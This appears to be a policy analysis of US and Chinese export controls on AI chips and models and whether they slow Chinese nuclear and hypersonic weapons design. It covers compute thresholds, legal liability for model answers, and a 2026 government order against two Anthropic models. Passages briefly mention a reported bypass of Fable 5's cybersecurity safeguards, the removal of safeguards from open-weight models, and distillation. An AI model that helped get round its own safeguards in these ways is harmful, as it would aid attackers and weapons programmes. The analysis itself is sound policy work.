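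The TPP formula gives a 64-bit operation four times the weight of a 16-bit one. But the H100 does 29 times as many operations a second at 16 bits as at 64, so its 16-bit AI performance determines its score. A chip built only for physics could do 74 trillion 64-bit operations a second, more than twice as many as an H100, and score 4,736. That is below the limit of 4,800, so only the density test could bring the chip under control.

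The mismatch is clear in the rule on rented computing. Measured in double precision, the limit on renting H100s is about four times as strict as the definition of a supercomputer that BIS adopted in 2022. The 758 H100s at the limit have a theoretical maximum of about 26 petaflops, while the definition starts at 100. Reaching 100 would take about 2,940 H100s, with a combined TPP of 47 million.

Other chips give very different results. The National Law Review calculated how many of each it takes to exceed 12 million TPP. The double-precision speeds are the manufacturers' theoretical maximums.

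| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million | Double precision, one chip (trillion operations a second) | Double precision, all of them (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 82 | 47 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 34 | 26 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 30 to 40 | 10 to 13 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | A little over 1 | About 0.3 |

All four clusters count the same under the rule, although the first can do more than a hundred times as much double-precision work as the last. Nvidia left most of the double-precision circuits out of the B300 to make room for AI arithmetic. If other makers do the same, a limit based on TPP will cover more and more chips of little use for traditional physics simulation.

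The January 2026 rule is also stricter on the chip that is less useful for simulation. Chinese buyers can now apply for the H200, but applications for the B300 are still denied by default. The B300 has more than three times the TPP of the H200, but less than a twentieth of its double-precision speed. The H200 can do about 34 trillion double-precision operations a second, compared with only about 1 trillion for the H800 and the H20, Nvidia's earlier chips for the Chinese market.

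H200 sales will not necessarily speed up weapons work in China, because a laboratory on the Entity List still cannot buy the chips legally and Chinese institutes already had other processors capable of double precision. But officials worried mainly about warhead simulation would have had good reason to prefer selling B300s over H200s, so BIS evidently set the thresholds with AI in mind.

### How much simulation fits under the threshold?

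By historical standards, 26 petaflops is a huge amount of computing. A single H100 could repeat the calculations for a late-1980s American warhead in minutes, so a threshold of 758 H100s has no effect on that kind of work.

But 26 petaflops is small compared with what American weapons laboratories use. El Capitan is about 70 times as fast in double precision, so it can do in five days what the 758 chips would need almost a year to do. The threshold might matter if a Chinese laboratory had a task for which this difference was decisive. BIS has set the threshold in TPP, and a cluster's TPP is not enough to determine whether it could do such a task.

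The speed of real programs also depends on memory bandwidth, which TPP leaves out. An H200 can load about 600 billion double-precision numbers a second from its memory, but it can do 34 trillion operations a second. To use the processor fully, a program would have to do about 57 operations on every number it loads. Many physics programs do only a few, and spend most of their time waiting for data. Such a program would run up to about 40 per cent faster on an H200 than on an H100, which has the same TPP but slower memory. BIS included a memory bandwidth limit in its January 2026 rule, but set it well above the H200's 4,800 gigabytes a second.

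Links between chips matter too, because engineers simulating the air around a missile divide it into blocks and give each chip one block, and the chips have to exchange results at every step. The 2022 test for links was therefore more relevant to physics than the density test that replaced it. The November 2026 rule counts chips in two cities that share work over a network the same as chips in one hall, although a single large simulation would run very slowly between them. The distance would matter much less to an engineer comparing a thousand separate designs, since each simulation could run on its own.

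### Physics on AI chips

Double precision is less of a barrier than it used to be, because programmers can do some physics with a mixture of precise and imprecise arithmetic. Suppose a program has to solve 7x = 22, and its fast arithmetic keeps only three digits. It first finds x = 3.14. It then uses double precision to calculate the remainder, 22 − 7 × 3.14 = 0.02. Fast arithmetic gives the correction, 0.02 ÷ 7 = 0.00286, and adding this to 3.14 gives 3.14286, which is right to six digits. In a large problem, the program can do most of the calculations in fast arithmetic.

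This makes a chip like the B300 more useful for simulation than its double-precision speed suggests. The method suits only some calculations, and it can fail when a small early error grows into a large one. Programmers also have to rewrite and recheck programs that may have taken decades to develop. The B300 is still fast in single precision, so a large enough cluster would count as a supercomputer under the 200-petaflop part of the 2022 definition.

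Low precision suits surrogate models much better. Rounding a number to 16 bits changes it by at most about 0.05 per cent, while Shukla and colleagues' surrogate for missile noses had an error of about 5.3 per cent in peak heating, so more exact arithmetic would hardly have improved it. TPP is therefore a reasonable measure of a chip's usefulness for this kind of work.

But the waverider study showed that surrogates of this kind need very little computing, so a state could build and run them far below 12 million TPP. TPP matters more for large language models, which take thousands of chips to train. These models could run the simulation programs for the engineers, as one did at Los Alamos.

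A weapons laboratory is also unlikely to rent chips for its own secret calculations, because it would be putting its designs on a foreign company's machines. More plausibly, a Chinese company would rent chips abroad to train a general-purpose model, and a laboratory would then run the finished model at home. The remote-access rule could slow that down by limiting Chinese AI in general. The effect on weapons would depend on how much such models help designers who already have working programs and test data.

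### The change in stated reasons

Before the chip rules, American officials talked mostly about supercomputers. When BIS listed seven Chinese supercomputing organisations in April 2021, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called supercomputing "vital for the development of many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons", citing nuclear and hypersonic weapons as examples, according to ITPro's *US limits exports to Chinese supercomputing entities*. That argument supports a limit on double-precision machines quite well.

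The 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the argument to AI chips. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* noted that BIS was now restricting ordinary commercial goods several steps further back in the supply chain than weapons controls usually reach. In 2023 BIS still mentioned the largest supercomputers, but alongside AI models that could improve weapons. The argument for a measure like total processing performance (TPP) is stronger if the danger comes from the models.

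The Trump administration also used the weapons argument at first. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and it warned companies about renting chips to others. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS would treat training AI models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS could therefore apply its catch-all controls to some rented computing, even though it had no specific rule against such rentals.

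In the background to the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote about American technological superiority and "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". The new conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States and to protect American supply. BIS did not mention nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles or weapons of mass destruction.

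This omission is weak evidence that officials had stopped believing in the danger. A warning about warheads would have been awkward in a rule that relaxed controls and allowed sales of the H200, which is at least as fast at physics calculations as the H100 that the 2022 rule had kept from China. BIS may have judged that its checks on buyers were enough, or that the benefit to weapons designers was small compared with the commercial and political benefits of selling, but it did not say which. If chips of this class were as important to warhead design as BIS suggested in 2022, it should have explained in January why it was relaxing the controls.

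Weapons came back in November. The press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gave the purpose as preventing companies from getting round existing restrictions and did not mention weapons. But in the background to the rule itself, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS warned that advanced AI could help to develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons". Cyber attacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation were its other examples. The passage named neither nuclear nor hypersonic weapons, and the danger it described came from AI models rather than from simulation. (BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", following an executive order.)

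Lawyers who advise companies on the rule describe a broader purpose. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as part of an effort to keep an American advantage in computing and AI. Morrison Foerster writes that the controls since 2022 have aimed to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for the most advanced AI models, for both military and civilian purposes. A limit on TPP suits that purpose much better than a concern about warhead simulation.

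In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated one use of rented chips separately. Companies may rent any amount of computing to run systems that recommend products or videos, provided they report it, because BIS judged that such systems do not pose the same threat. It could also have treated physics simulation separately, by setting a lower limit on double-precision speed. BIS already had a suitable measure, the adjusted peak performance it adopted in 2006, but did not use it for either of the 2026 thresholds.

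## Can AI models and their answers be controlled as exports?

Limits on chips affect who can train and run an AI model. But a finished model can leave a country as a file, and its answers cross borders whenever a foreign user asks it something. American officials could apply several laws to models and their answers. Most of these laws are older than chat models, and it is often unclear how they apply.

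### Knowingly helping a weapons programme

The broadest of these laws are the catch-all controls on items that the sender knows will serve a weapons programme. They have covered software and technical knowledge as well as goods for more than 30 years. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, argues that they already apply to AI. An American company that knowingly sent a model of any size to a foreign warhead laboratory without a licence would break the law.

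Under these rules, exporters count as "knowing" about a weapons use if it is highly probable or if they deliberately avoid finding out. If a sale looks suspicious, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before going ahead. BIS can also tell a company, through an "is informed" notice, that a particular transaction could serve a weapons programme, and from then on the company needs a licence.

A companion rule bars Americans and American companies, wherever they are, from supporting a foreign weapons programme without a licence, even if all the software they use is foreign or free to download. CSET argues that this raises no free-speech problem because the rule restricts conduct, not the publication of information. In December 2022 Congress also let BIS restrict American support for foreign military, security and intelligence services in general.

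These rules don't reach foreigners abroad who use foreign technology, and they depend heavily on what the exporter knows. That dependence is already a problem for chip sales to China, and it is a bigger one for AI companies. A chip seller at least has a named buyer and a delivery address, while a chat model may have hundreds of millions of users, some using false names.

### Technical information

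Governments also control the information needed to make certain listed goods, whether or not the sender knows of any weapons use. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Kolja Brockmann explains how these controls might apply to AI. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, states control technical information only if it is "required" for a listed product to reach the performance that put it on the list. They control software that is specially designed or modified for a listed product. Basic scientific research and information in the public domain are generally exempt.

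By these tests, a surrogate model trained on a company's own missile simulations would probably need a licence, because the company built it to help that missile perform. A general chat model probably wouldn't, because it isn't specific to missiles. Brockmann suggests looking at the training data for signs of purpose, since people who collect and label data usually have a use in mind. He also warns that states interpret the tests differently, and that controlling every widely useful model would seriously disrupt trade and AI development.

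The technical-data rules therefore fit specialised models best, and weapons makers already have good reasons to keep those secret. The rules are also hard to enforce, because a model sent over a network never passes through customs and investigators need computer forensics to prove that anyone sent it. Some researchers don't realise that they are exporters.

### A foreign user's question

An answer from a chat model might need an export licence even if the model itself does not. Suppose an engineer abroad asks a public American model about a missile component and gets a correct, detailed answer that nobody has published. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an article by staff of the Law Reform Institute, argues that such an answer can be controlled technical data. American rules define technical data by its content, so it does not matter whether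 a person or a machine wrote it.

The engineer received the information, so can't be the exporter. The article concludes that the exporter is the AI company, at least when the same company builds and runs the model, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. This is a reasonable reading of the rules, but neither BIS nor the State Department, which controls technical data about weapons, has issued authoritative guidance on AI answers.

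Not knowing about the exchange is no defence against civil penalties under the technical-data rules, even if the user tricked the model into answering. Whether anyone at the company knew matters a great deal under the catch-all controls and the rule on American support. The table shows how the two sets of rules would apply to different answers if the authors are right about who the exporter is.

| What the model gives the foreign user | Technical-data controls | Controls on knowingly helping a weapons programme |
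|---|---|---|
| A passage from a published textbook | No licence needed | Licence needed only if the company knows that it is helping such a programme |
| Unpublished details of a listed missile component | Licence needed for many countries, whatever the company knows | The same |
| Help with ordinary programming | Usually no licence needed | The same |

The catch-all rules could be harder on a careful company that monitors its users than on a careless one that doesn't, because a classifier that flags a conversation as weapons work gives the company a warning it can't safely ignore. A company with no classifier might say it knew nothing, although BIS could reply that it deliberately avoided finding out. Strict civil liability works in the opposite direction, because it gives every company a reason to block controlled answers.

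AI companies could argue that their models learn mostly from public text, so the models' answers are public information. The article replies that a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and that an answer to one user is not a publication. The first point is stronger. A page stays public when a librarian copies it for one reader, so an answer that only repeats published material should stay exempt.

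The Law Reform Institute also tested public models from four leading American developers, with help from an expert on the State Department's rules. Each model produced information that the rules would probably cover in at least one category of military equipment. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get around safeguards. But they didn't build anything to check whether the answers were right, and they kept the categories secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them concerned missiles or nuclear weapons. The results are better evidence of the companies' legal risk than of how much the models would help someone build a weapon, because controlled information can be of little use for that purpose.

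A company can't realistically check every answer for controlled information. Classifying one piece of information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misstate. Giving controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so the rules also affect a company's own foreign staff. Blocking every subject the rules touch would make the models much less useful for ordinary engineering and research, while Chinese competitors face no comparable limits. One proposal is to set strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones elsewhere.

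### Secret nuclear data

The United States has a stricter law for nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, Congress continued the wartime bomb project's secrecy in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and created a category called Restricted Data. It covers information about making nuclear weapons and producing fissile material, unless the government has released it. Under a rule lawyers call "born secret", Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out, whereas other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it.

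Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, apply the rule to AI. Their main precedent is a 1979 case about *The Progressive*, an American magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had used only interviews and public sources. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together, and a judge temporarily blocked it. Zhang and Henderson think that a model's answer could break the law in the same way, even if the model had learned only from public text.

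Under the Atomic Energy Act, it is a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. In the 1979 case, the judge seems to have taken the publisher's "reason to believe" for granted once he accepted that the article could be harmful. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could treat an AI company the same way, especially if the company had publicly warned that its models might help people make nuclear weapons. If they are right, warning the public about the risks would make a company easier to prosecute.

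Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" that a company would be liable for such an answer, which seems too confident. The 1979 ruling was a preliminary order that does not bind other courts. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

Still, the law fills a gap in export controls, because a company can't assume that public sources make an answer legal. It also covers answers to Americans at home. But it doesn't cover hypersonic missiles, except for any nuclear warhead they carry.

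Zhang and Henderson also distinguish between closed models, which a company runs on its own machines, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. The company behind a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only an answer containing Restricted Data would be secret. Nobody can reliably filter a downloaded model. If the model had learned Restricted Data that a user could extract, the weights might be secret. The developer might need the government's help to find out. Zhang and Henderson want a clear procedure for this that smaller developers can use too.

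### Model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also covered the models themselves. It required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, starting at 10^26 training operations (100 trillion trillion). An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so reaching the threshold would take about 28 million chip-hours at full speed, ten times what DeepSeek reported for the final training run of V3. With 758 H100s, the limit for rented computing in the November 2026 rule, it would take more than four years.

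BIS also covered weights produced abroad on chips that depend on American technology, but it did not treat ordinary use of a model as an export. According to the unofficial text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), approved data centre operators could still let customers send questions to a model over a network. BIS tried to keep the weights from spreading because anyone who has them can remove a model's safeguards and run it in private.

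A state weapons laboratory would want its own copy of a model for secret work, as Los Alamos did with o3. The control on weights therefore suited the concern about China's laboratories better than any restriction on chat access would have.

BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) named chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear ones, in the official reasons for the framework. The threshold would also have missed surrogate models for missile design, because training them takes too little computing to reach it. The technical-data controls might cover them.

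Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, but the Trump administration abandoned it two days before that deadline. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, writing that it "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). There is therefore no evidence on whether the control on weights would have worked.

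In the law journal article *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) explains why the government has imposed so few controls on AI software. Before BIS controls an emerging technology, the Export Control Reform Act requires it to consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how the control would affect American developers, and whether it would stop the technology from spreading. Cremean concludes that most controls on AI software would do badly on these points, partly because developers share so much of the software openly.

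### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both were the same underlying model. Anthropic offered it to the public with safeguards as Fable 5, and to a limited group with some safeguards removed as Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

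Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that Anthropic could not reliably screen its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. A US official confirmed the letter to reporters, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Officials gave Anthropic no specific reason in the letter. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government to be worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government had given it only verbal evidence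 of the problem.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce used an "is informed" notice, citing a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, and a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence use the models served, or why a rule about a few countries justified excluding the citizens of all the others.

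Commerce's reported reasons for acting were cyber attacks and military intelligence, and nothing in these accounts suggests that nuclear weapons or hypersonic missiles were among them. The episode is therefore poor evidence that officials thought these models could help design weapons. A case about biological or chemical weapons would have been easier to make, since Anthropic itself had concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

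The order also raised the question of whether using a model over the internet is an export. Giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a deemed export only if someone "releases" it, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but never its weights or code, and BIS had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The *Harvard Law Review* essay therefore calls it a considerable stretch to treat a chat as a release of the model.

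The government's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, in which a developer sends a model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this. But the essay points out that BIS does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. Commerce could instead have argued that particular answers contained controlled information, as in the missile example. But its letter named the models and did not identify any such answers.

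The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that access to a model is not a release. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the order completely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

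A Reuters report carried by CNA mentions no conditions. But it quotes Lutnick as saying officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, so the company may have made changes or promises first.

The order showed that a government can have a closed model withdrawn worldwide within hours, which it could never do with chips already sold. But the order was blunt, cutting off American users and allies along with everyone else. The government can sometimes get a similar result without an order. According to Reuters, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners.

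### China's draft controls

China has begun to treat its own AI models as something to control. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the country's list of restricted technologies, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Companies would need a licence to export the weights and core technology of a large model that met any one of three tests:

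- at least 10^26 operations of training, the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule;
- at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model;
- a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, safety or number of uses.

The second test is stricter for Chinese companies than the first. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26 operations, and the largest training run had used about a fifth of that, but four models had at least two trillion parameters. Many Chinese companies build models that use only a small part of their parameters for each piece of text, which reduces the computation needed to train a very large model. A company could avoid the second test by building a slightly smaller model, though a successful one might still meet the third.

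The ministries opened the draft to comment for a month, but told companies to register exports of the listed technologies immediately. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing a model's weights. Weights that are already public would be exempt, so companies have a reason to publish their next models before the rules become final.

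ChinaTalk says China's rules aim to protect intellectual property and state security, and that the controls on large models mainly serve the first aim. The rules would not keep any model from China's own weapons designers, who need no export licence to use a Chinese model. But if the rules led Chinese companies to stop publishing their largest models, foreign newcomers would find it harder to get a powerful model without safeguards, which would serve one American aim whether or not China intended it.

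### Open-weight models

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. Anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model on a private machine, where the company can't screen conversations with a classifier or close the user's account. A weapons laboratory could use the model for secret work without having to steal it.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the US government undermined its own controls by exempting open-weight models in January 2025. But BIS reasoned that a licence requirement achieves little if people can download something better, so it also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Goodman and colleagues applied the same reasoning to computers in 1995, when they estimated the fastest machine a foreign buyer could get despite the controls. For AI models, the company that publishes the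 strongest weights sets that level, and it may well be Chinese.

A government could try to stop its own companies from publishing models, but in the United States this would run into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights themselves, but that restricting their open release would be a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance, which American courts are very reluctant to allow. The closest precedent for such a restriction is the Atomic Energy Act, but to use it the government would need to find the secret before the company published the model. The 1979 case under the Act collapsed once similar information was in print.

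The catch-all controls also do little to stop publication, because a company that posts a file online usually doesn't know who will download it. American law can still apply to Americans who help with a weapon. An American engineer who adapted a Chinese open-weight model for a foreign missile maker without a licence would be breaking the law, even though anyone could download the model for free.

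## Have the controls slowed weapons design, and would different ones work better?

Analysts have measured the effect of chip controls on China's AI industry with some success, but nobody has published a measurement of any effect on its weapons programmes. Outsiders can therefore only compare the number of chips China has with the number a weapons laboratory would want.

### China's chip supply

Analysts measure a mix of chips in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's speed at AI arithmetic relative to Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly all acquired by the end of 2025.

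| Source of the computing | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented from data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The rental figure is the least certain, because the author had to guess how much capacity Chinese companies use in foreign data centres. In a second ChinaTalk estimate, a colleague worked backwards from the computing that Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The colleague warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

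The research group Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. One starts with the alleged cases, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, a rate borrowed partly from research on tax evasion. The other method uses the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells. The total depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, but trade records also suggest that smuggling is large. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

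ChinaTalk's total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide, or about 9 per cent without rented computing. The lower figure fits Epoch AI's separate finding, from customs records, that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States.

The controls explain a good part of that gap. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 limits, and got computing power equal to about 220,000 H100s. Two of the smuggling cases on Epoch AI's list imply a price of about $25,000 for an H100. At that price, the same money would have bought about 720,000 H100s, more than three times as much computing power. The loss was smaller for running trained models, which the H20 does unusually well.

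Chinese companies have not made up the difference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, or less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, which Chinese manufacturers can make only in small quantities. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese AI companies had responded to the shortage by designing more efficient models.

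Beijing is responsible for some of the shortage. The United States approved the sale of 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. But Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that none of the H200s had arrived by May, and Nvidia said in August that the Chinese government was restricting some sales. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s in the three months to October before it stopped shipping them, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

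### What has happened to the weapons

China's arsenal grew quickly while the United States tightened the controls. Erickson (2025) quotes the Pentagon's estimate that the stockpile rose from the "low 200s" of warheads around 2020 to the "low 600s" in 2024. SIPRI put the stockpile at about 620 in 2026. According to an American intelligence estimate reported by The Washington Times (2026), China had 600 hypersonic missiles by 2025 and will have 4,000 by 2035.

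Supporters of the controls might cite the Pentagon's observation, reported by the Federation of American Scientists, that China produced warheads more slowly in 2024 than in previous years, though the Pentagon still expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. But a laboratory short of computers could keep copying an existing design, so a lack of computing would be more likely to result in cruder or delayed new designs, which outsiders can't observe very well.

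It may also be too early to see any effect. Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst at the think tank Defense Priorities, said that the controls would not stop weapons due by 2027 and that their main target was probably "capabilities that would be ready in 2035". If so, the growth of the arsenal does not show that the controls have failed, but supporters cannot yet point to a success.

### How many chips would a laboratory need?

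The most common objection to the weapons argument for the controls is that a weapons laboratory needs few chips and will get them before other users. When Huawei launched a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip in 2023, the think tank CSIS wrote that such manufacturing capacity would "inevitably" become available to the Chinese military.

The smallest machine that counts as a supercomputer under the 2022 rule runs at 100 petaflops. Building one takes about 2,940 H100s, roughly a thousandth of China's estimated supply. Even if the controls had kept out 99 per cent of that supply, the remaining 28,000 H100-equivalents would be more than nine times as many as a laboratory would need to build one.

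Matching El Capitan, the fastest American weapons supercomputer, would be harder but still possible. It would take about 53,000 H100s running at their theoretical maximum speed. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 169,000 chips into China in 2024, about 83 per cent of them H100s or H200s. Those roughly 140,000 chips could do more than twice as much double-precision work as El Capitan, though they are scattered among many owners.

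A laboratory would also have to buy the chips without attracting attention. The contracts in The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) averaged about $250,000, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. Assembling a 100-petaflop machine would take about 300 such contracts, which is slow but feasible for a state. Larger orders are riskier. Epoch AI cites a broker whose $120 million order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff. Nvidia would not repair a large cluster of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers could.

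The objection is therefore convincing for a machine of a few thousand chips but less so for one of 50,000. China's own supercomputers make machines of either size less necessary, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*.

### Domestic substitutes

Some critics argue that the controls made China stronger. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, writes that Chinese companies relied overwhelmingly on American AI technology five years ago and that uncertainty about supply pushed them towards Huawei. He accepts that the controls delayed Chinese projects, but adds that "delays are not the same as strategic success". Castro runs a think tank whose supporters include corporations. Huawei's sales fit his account, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown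 in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026.

But Beijing wanted its own chips long before 2022. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee in January 2026 that China had put an estimated $145 billion into its chip industry since 2014. Pottinger (2026), in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, also quoted a Chinese industry official who said the country's determination to innovate independently would "remain unwavering" even if it imported Nvidia chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite reports that Beijing approved some H200 imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips. American sales would therefore probably not have stopped China's effort to make its own chips, although the controls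 gave Huawei more customers and may have sped up that effort.

The dispute over whether the controls sped Huawei up or slowed it down matters less for weapons than for the AI industry, because a weapons laboratory could already get Chinese chips. Huawei makes far too few chips to supply all of China's AI companies, but a few thousand for a laboratory would be about 0.2 per cent of what it will make in 2026.

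Nvidia claims that China has enough domestic chips for every military use, "with millions to spare" in the version SpaceDaily quoted. Nvidia is roughly right about the number of chips. ChinaTalk's list includes about 2.4 million Chinese-made chips, although on average each does little more than a third of the AI work of an H100.

The usefulness of these chips for physics is less clear. H100-equivalents do not account for double-precision performance or memory speed. The shortage of fast memory has affected Huawei's designs, and about half of the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026 will have less than half the memory bandwidth of an H100. A laboratory could compensate by using more of them, or use smuggled Nvidia chips for work that needs fast memory.

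Huang also argues for selling chips to China to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, he said China had "more than ample" technology for its national security needs. The two claims are compatible only if military demand is small compared with commercial demand. It probably is, but that means commercial sales matter much more to the AI race than to weapons design.

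### Does scarcity still hurt weapons designers?

Supporters reply that controls can work even if some chips are smuggled. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) told The Cipher Brief that even with the present level of smuggling, they impose a "large differential cost" on Chinese AI. For a weapons laboratory, the extra cost depends on the size of the machine. Smuggled chips can sell for up to twice the normal price, according to Epoch AI, so 2,940 H100s might cost about $150 million instead of $75 million. The difference is about the price of one and a half of the American navy's hypersonic missiles. For a machine to match El Capitan, the extra cost could be $1.3 billion, more than the $910 million that the NNSA requested for simulation and computing for 2027. A government could pay that too, but it might reasonably decide not to.

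A shortage of chips could also limit large design searches, in which engineers simulate many candidates. Suppose that each full simulation occupied 1,000 H100s for a day and a laboratory wanted to run 1,000 of them. The laboratory would need about 11 months with 3,000 chips, or 19 days with 53,000. This is probably the best case for the controls, because a designer who gets results in weeks can go through several rounds of changes in a year. But a surrogate model could cut the number of full simulations to perhaps 100, which 3,000 chips would finish in about a month.

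Supporters also argue that a chip shortage forces Beijing to choose between users. Chinese companies do feel the shortage. Pottinger quoted Lin Junyang, an AI scientist at Alibaba, who said that because of the gap in computing, there was at most a 20 per cent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years. But the shortage protects the United States from new warheads only if weapons laboratories get fewer chips, and a government that treats its deterrent as a priority would more likely take chips from Alibaba.

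A laboratory might still suffer indirectly if the shortage left China with weaker general-purpose models. Sanders expects China to remain a "fast follower" in AI as long as the United States keeps its lead in computing. The American laboratories' experience suggests that following behind would do little harm, since they designed Aires Tide with o3 after OpenAI had released a successor. Waiting a few months for a better model matters less than the time it takes to connect any model to secret programs and data.

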